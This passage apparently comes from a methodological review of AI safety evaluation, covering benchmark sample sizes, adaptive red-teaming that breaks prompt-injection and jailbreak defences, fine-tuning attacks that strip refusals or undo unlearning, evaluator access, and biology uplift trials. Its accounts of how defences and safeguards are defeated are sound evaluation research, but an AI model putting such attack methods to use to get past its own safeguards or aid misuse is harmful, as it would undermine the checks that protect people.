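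The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge missed 23.6% of real failures, as the one behind FAR.AI's leaderboard did, the test would need 391 items instead of the 299 in the table. That judge would also wrongly flag about 12 of a perfectly safe model's answers to 520 items, so someone has to read the flagged answers before anyone can call a result clean.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

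The likelihood ratio of a clean result depends on what counts as a safe system. Kaur supposes that the safe model has half the harm rate of the unsafe one, since safety reports often claim a reduction of that size. The ratio is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before it is tested on 520 items. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of items and a safe one on 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 43%. At 0.01% and 0.005%, it stays close to 50%.

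This comparison needs more items than the one in the table. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing the table's 299 items, so a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about twentyfold if the alternative is a model that never fails. If the alternative is a model with a 0.5% rate, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 4.5, because the safer model might well have failed too. A tenfold cut then takes 458 clean answers.

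Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, and says that at a 1% failure rate the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This could mislead readers, because at that rate both results suggest that the model is the safer one. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 items, so a single failure is fewer than expected. For rarer harms, a failure is evidence that the model is unsafe, and it is much stronger evidence than a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by about a quarter of one percent.

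Kaur then takes 100,000 independent items as the limit on how large a benchmark can be built. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even that many clean answers wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, since nobody has good estimates, but argues that developers who suspect that one is should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence, such as attack campaigns that adapt to the model.

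The limit of 100,000 items assumes a budget that a wealthy developer could exceed. But the number of items needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so any budget eventually becomes too small. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Writing hundreds of thousands of realistic, distinct dangerous requests is probably harder than paying for the answers.

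Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more items than bounding one model's harm rate. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. If the old model fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%, Kaur's simulations give AdvBench 23% power and HarmBench 19%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 3,700 items per model. These figures treat the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models item by item, which gives a more precise result when they tend to fail on the same items.

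### Related items

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ requires independent items, but benchmark writers often produce many items from one idea. Suppose AdvBench's 520 requests were 52 ideas, each worded ten ways, and a model always treated all ten wordings alike. The test would contain only 52 independent observations, and the upper bound after a clean result would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

Usually the overlap is only partial. Statisticians describe it with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if related items behave independently and 1 if they always give the same result. For groups of m items, the effective sample size is

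n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the 520 items would provide about as much information as 274 independent items. Kaur warns that using this number in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

Grouping related questions can greatly reduce the information a benchmark provides. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has roughly 5,000 questions in groups of about 45, each based on one rule. The correlation within groups averages 0.9, so the questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

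At other times the loss is small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, with questions grouped by subject. The grouping roughly halved the effective sample size in the median comparison, but divided it by 31.5 in the worst. The loss also depends on which statistic is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

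Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for harmful requests in general, but duplication within benchmarks is a reason to worry. Golchin and Wetter compared the items in AdvBench with each other and found that over 45% were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser threshold, only 11% were unique, against 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16%. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, so these percentages can't be used as ρ. A clean result can't supply ρ either, because when every item has the same outcome there is no variation to measure. Evaluators have to estimate ρ from models that failed some of the items, or assume a cautious value.

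Asking the same question several times creates the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful answer. The 1,640 answers aren't 1,640 independent tests. The report also doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

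### More attempts than the test contained

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items, while people send the most popular models billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address this difference in scale by getting more information from each item. A model's answers vary from run to run, so every request has some probability of getting a harmful answer, even if the model refused it in the test. That probability may be 1 in 10,000 for one request and 1 in a billion for another, but a benchmark records both as passes.

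They found that the probability for the most dangerous request rises predictably as the number of requests grows. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, so testers can predict failures at larger scale from a test in which nothing went wrong.

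Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024, using automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts this imprecise are useful as a warning but can't certify safety. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

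The risk from an AI agent's repeated attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent at the beginning of each one, because the agent would rarely complete the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which an agent failed all ten tries at each step. At 97.5% confidence, that record is consistent with an 8.8% chance of success per try at every step.

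If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 16,600. The probability of finishing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test guarantees a probability below 1% for only 10 tries. After 40 tries, an agent with an 8.8% chance per step would have finished nearly half the time. Both calculations assume that the agent's chances never exceed those in the test, so an agent that learned from its failures could do better.

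### Test prompts and real prompts

A clean result limits the likely rate of harmful answers only for requests like those in the benchmark, unless there is reason to think the model treats other requests the same way. Suppose a model always gives harmful answers to requests in some unusual format, and that format makes up 1 in 10,000 of the requests from which a benchmark draws its items. A 520-item test will be clean 95% of the time, but if a tenth of the requests users send are in that format, a tenth of real requests will get harmful answers.

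Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that people had typed into chatbots to see how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so testing a model on both still doesn't cover ordinary use.

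This gap is less damaging than it sounds, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, and a set of harmful requests ought to look different from everyday chat. For misuse, the important comparison is with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The benchmarks could be very different from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send. Golchin and Wetter believe they don't, because real attackers would avoid such incriminating language, but they compare the benchmarks with general descriptions of attacks, not a sample of real ones. Kaur argues that collecting such a sample is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks, and the developers who monitor their own systems are best placed to do it.

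### The API and the chat window

Evaluators usually run benchmarks through the API, while most people use a website or an app. The developer may add hidden instructions, filters and tools to the website or app, so the same question can get a different answer there.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and the matching model in OpenAI's API 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, asking each question three times in each setting. With web search off, the chat version scored almost three points lower on both benchmarks, although the difference on the bias questions could have been chance. With search on, both versions scored lower than before, and the chat version scored nearly four points higher than the API version on the safety questions. In one setting, answers to 21% of the questions varied across the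 three runs. Only four questions ever produced a refusal, and three of them did so in just one of three runs, so a user who was refused might get an answer by asking again.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found the same pattern more widely. Between March and May 2026 they ran nine benchmarks on seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with search and other tools off where possible. API scores were on average 3.4 points higher than chatbot scores. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The interface also changed how some systems ranked. On the social bias questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

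Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results by adding leaked or published versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. The average gap, ignoring its direction, shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They couldn't confirm that each company runs the same model in chat and through the API, so part of the gap may come from different models.

Few of these questions ask for harmful help. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) came closer, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025 with 100 questions and statements on subjects such as violence, drugs and hate. According to one automated judge, both chat versions refused or filtered 18% of the time, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for OpenAI's. A separate classifier put the overall rates at 82% for chat and 58% for the APIs. The two sets of rates differ so much that only the direction is credible,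 with more refusals and filtering in chat than through the APIs.

Together, these audits suggest that an API test may overstate how readily the chat product helps with misuse and understate problems such as sycophancy, so no single correction would fix both errors. The test date also matters, since *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed between the API and the chat window, and between tests of the same named model at different times.

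Evaluators whose threat model is a novice with a chat account should therefore run their benchmarks on the chat product, but outsiders can't easily run large tests there. Wang and colleagues asked only 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services and triggering their bot defences. At that pace, the 29,956 items needed to test for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 25 days, during which the developer might change the model.

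## Red teaming and tampering with model weights

A benchmark's items stay the same however the model answers, whereas attackers read each answer before deciding what to try next. Some also study how a defence works and design their attack around it. Security researchers call both adaptive attacks. Red teamers use them because a system that blocks every prompt on a list may still fail against someone who keeps changing the prompt.

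### Attacks that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the system's responses, and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One used the target model's gradients to choose words, one trained a language model to write better attacks, and one generated new prompts from old ones with a genetic algorithm. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

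Researchers re-tested 12 published defences, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

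Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Its own fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the figures were 2% and 96%. PIGuard did somewhat better than the other filters, but the search still got past it 71% of the time.

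These results don't rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmarks from its original paper. They also gave the attacker ample computing power and didn't study how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that failed might still require more effort to attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard tries to estimate that effort. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which is especially important in adaptive testing because a search for prompts that score highly with an automated judge will also find prompts that the judge wrongly marks as successful.

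### The worst behaviour found and the worst possible

A system's worst possible behaviour is at least as bad as the worst a red team has found. It could be much worse, because nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

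An automated search for attacks gets closer to the true worst case when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with only a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, hidden instructions probably caused it. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time once it had the details. The search also did worse than people on a subset of the scenarios, where it succeeded 69% of the time and the contest participants collectively succeeded every time.

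Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. At most, an evaluator can show that serious attempts to break it failed. Some newer defences have survived such attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets from nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter can search for a specific secret, and there is no comparable list of every dangerous answer about chemistry.

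Other defences use rules enforced outside the model to restrict an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking these defences with full knowledge of their rules, and says that nobody yet knows whether they would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

### What a failed campaign is worth

Suppose a red team spends a month attacking a model and gets nothing. Kaur shows that the value of this result depends on two numbers: the chance q₁ that the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe model, and the chance q₀ that it would succeed against a safe one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

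(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A failure therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, it fails against only 15% of them. A failure then cuts the odds by only a third, because the campaign rarely fails against either kind of model.

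For someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, the results change that probability as follows:

| Success against unsafe and safe models | After one failed campaign | After five failed campaigns | After one successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.7% | under 0.001% | 69% |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 14% | 3.2% | 21% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Five failures of the less discriminating campaign are worth less than one failure of the other. Kaur calls the strength of this evidence the campaign's discrimination and measures it in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

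κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

This gives 3.17 bits for the first campaign and 0.58 for the second. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 benchmark items and a safe one on half as many, an evaluator would need about 4,400 items without a failure to match 3.17 bits. A good campaign can therefore provide evidence about rare harms that a benchmark of any reasonable size can't. The success rates are hypothetical ones that Kaur chose to illustrate the calculation.

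A red-teaming campaign can succeed against a safe model because the judge counts harmless answers as harmful, or because the goal is something any textbook explains. Readers can't tell this from a published attack success rate, so a team that reports a near-perfect rate may have run a campaign like the one in the table's last row.

To find q₁, evaluators need a positive control. Just as a medical laboratory checks a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus, a red team can run its campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed on them.

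The control also needs enough runs to estimate q₁ precisely. If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs on the control model, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ is about 56% to almost 100%. If q₁ is at the lower end and q₀ is still 0.1, a failed campaign would only halve the odds. Estimating q₀ is harder because evaluators would need a model they know is safe, but an upper limit on q₀ is enough to set a minimum strength for the evidence.

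The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke can be used to check how well the fixed attacks in the original papers detect weaknesses. All 12 defences had weaknesses, but most had passed their original tests with attack success rates near zero, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a defence is strong. This sample may make the fixed attacks look worse than they are, because researchers seldom publish a defence that fails its own test.

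The calculation counts each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. The 15,000 attacks that the output filter survived weren't independent trials either, because the attacker learned from round to round, so the zero-failure formula can't be used to put the filter's leak rate below 1 in 5,000. Even separate teams aren't fully independent if they use the same toolkit.

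### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Evaluators can also tamper with the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights (pruning) or changing its internal activations while it runs. Che and colleagues compared prompt attacks and tampering on models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Saving eight versions from each method and adding one published model gave them 65 models. They attacked each with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, then measured its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for the best version from four of the methods, along with the original model:

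| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering showed that most of the knowledge was still in the model after representation rerouting, although the prompt attacks alone had suggested it was gone. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid most of the methods, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

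Tampering also gave some warning of prompt attacks that the defences hadn't faced in training. The better of two kinds of few-shot fine-tuning, which uses a small number of examples, did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that was kept secret from the researchers who had built the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Separately, Che and colleagues used the results of some attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on each model. Adding tampering results raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

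Few-shot fine-tuning was therefore a conservative estimate, because it usually overstated how vulnerable a model was to prompts. This pattern is empirical and not guaranteed. The original model was an exception, since it had no suppressed knowledge to restore and the best prompt attack did better than tampering. All 65 models also descend from that one original, with eight versions per method, so 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be for unrelated models. When the institute tested the models on a different set of biology questions, tampering results on the first set did little to predict the scores.

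Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to be more successful than the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one predicted the success of the other.

### TamperBench

Tampering studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and training settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model-attack pair, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

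A result counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but answers few knowledge questions correctly. One version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

With the limit in place, the worst attack on each model scored above 0.74. Five of the 21 models had defences built in. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model's knowledge score was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores as high as those for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The judge doesn't establish that the answers are correct. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defences based on refusal, so the results don't cover models whose developers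 removed dangerous material from the training data.

Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a well-tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence tuned in this way brought the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore keep a company from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards while adapting it, but it wouldn't stop someone who intended to remove them.

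Developers of defences also often assume a particular kind of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) attacks defences against fine-tuning without any training, for example by editing out the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Tampering results are therefore lower bounds too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this explicit by defining resistance as the number of training steps an attack needs to reach a set level of performance. A guarantee for a family of attacks has to hold for every attack in it, and an attack from a different family could need fewer steps.

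According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

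### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

For an open-weight model, the important question is what it can do once someone has removed its refusals. OpenAI investigated this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model much further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

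First they rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

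The biology training had a large effect. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A refusal test would not have revealed this ability. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, and it scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of the internal biology tests.

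After the hacking training, scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management.

OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model fell below "High" in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss added little to the biological capabilities already available from open models. They hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more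 dangerous than it was.

Wallace and colleagues probably underestimate absolute risk. They admit that they had limited training data and simple tools, and that an attacker could train the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with other models will also become outdated quickly, since every open release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each added very little, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

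Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### When to assume the worst case

Developers have good reason to test open-weight models against the most capable attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like those of a developer. A public release reaches all four tiers, and once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and shared the result, a novice can download it. Tse and colleagues therefore consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open release. Some of them work at Z.AI, which gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after completing its safety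 evaluations.

The same test can overstate the risk from a model available only through a guarded service. In Che and colleagues' study, the best prompt attack on the representation rerouting model scored 28%, barely better than guessing, while tampering scored 66%. Someone limited to prompts would have scored much closer to 28%, and a real service would add filters and account bans. A developer who relied on the tampering score might withhold a useful model that the service's safeguards could have protected.

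Tampering also can't show which of two services has better safeguards. If it defeats every model, it succeeds equally often whether the service around the model is safe or unsafe, so Kaur's measure of discrimination is zero. Tampering is still useful for closed models when the threat model includes theft of the weights, or when customers can fine-tune the model through the API. It may also reveal that a model has kept knowledge that prompt attacks haven't yet brought out.

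### The access evaluators get

Outside evaluators can run these tests only if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
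| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tune on the evaluator's own data and see token probabilities and some activations | Substantial, such as the filters' measured performance | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect and change all internal states, and choose the training objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

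A test report should list the evaluator's specific permissions, because papers define access labels such as "black-box" differently. Nasr and colleagues count seeing token probabilities as black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the US and UK government institutes as examples of evaluators who have had more access. Outsiders also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That is enough time to try existing attacks, but seldom enough to design new ones or restart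 a failed campaign.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access to a model. Evaluators could leak ways around the safeguards or work out details of the model's design, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators fine-tune and inspect the model through a special API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

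An easier option is to give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse, and let them switch off the filters. This requires only black-box access. Evaluators can then compare this version with the finished product on the same tasks to see how much the safeguards contribute. A helpful-only version still understates the worst case for stolen weights, because a thief could train the model further. In OpenAI's biology tests, part of the improvement from such training was new skill, beyond what the model could already do once it stopped refusing.

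## Trials that measure how much AI helps people do harm

A model that answers hard biology questions is dangerous only if somebody can act on the answers. Uplift trials test whether people can do so by comparing how well volunteers perform with and without an AI system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference larger than chance would explain is probably due to the AI.

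### The design

The participants in a trial determine which actor in the threat model it represents. A trial with students who have never worked in a laboratory estimates how much AI helps a beginner, not a trained biologist. How the AI system is set up determines how much access that actor is assumed to have. Participants who get a model with its filters switched off represent someone who has already bypassed the filters.

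The comparison group should have every tool this actor would have without the AI system, which usually means the open web with AI tools blocked. A result from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suggests how much this baseline can matter. AI helped their novices on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. For the eighth, a virology design problem, they gave everyone the published paper that described the method, and the group with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for the group without. They suspect that access to that paper removed the AI's advantage, although an omission from the participants' instructions also makes this result harder to interpret.

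All the trials in this section compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure what a new model adds beyond the models people can already use.

Volunteers can't make a real weapon, so researchers give them a safe proxy task that calls for similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, advise choosing a task that suits the threat model. A task that needs expensive software, for instance, is a poor proxy for what a lone amateur would do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to show that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks before relying on it. Their suggested minimum, an R² above 0.25 on new data, could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can ethically test whether results on a harmless task predict results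 in a real attack.

The people who score the results shouldn't know which group produced them. Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, and that may affect how hard they try.

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. Others report the difference between the groups or an odds ratio. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, the difference is 12 percentage points, the ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial the group without AI may have failed by chance. Five people who each have a 20% chance of success will all fail about a third of the time.

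They also recommend testing the AI system on its own. This shows whether people improve on the model's work or only pass it along.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of uplift studies of general-purpose AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns similar advice into 33 guidelines. It emphasizes two problems that older rules for medical trials hardly cover: people in the comparison group who use a chatbot anyway, and models that change during the trial.

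### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of unaided beginners complete a task, and evaluators want to be able to detect a rise to 20%. By convention they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and ask for 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates and p̄ is their average, each group needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

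The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p̄ at 0.15, the top of the fraction is about 1.99 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs 199 people. The same formula gives these group sizes for other cases, though it is only approximate when the numbers are small:

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
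|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 329 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 719 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 32 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 470 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning a trial around the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold rise in the success rate. The sample size needed also depends on how many beginners can do the task without AI. A fivefold rise is easy to detect if one in ten can, but hard if only one in a hundred can.

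They also call for 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, which reduces power for a given sample size. This sensibly protects against false discoveries in ordinary science, but a safety trial with 199 people per group would miss a rise from 10% to 20% about half the time.

### Novices in the laboratory

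The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and trained everyone for four hours in using language models. They assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers off.

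Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The instructions gave them goals but no methods. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together before other staff scored it.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting completions by about three-quarters to AI multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

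The AI group did better on the smaller outcomes. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but excluding everyone else loses some of the protection of random assignment. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

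After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Those AI models therefore probably give novices a modest benefit, and are unlikely to give them a very large one. The estimate doesn't cover the whole route to a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project.

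A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more striking result but much weaker evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

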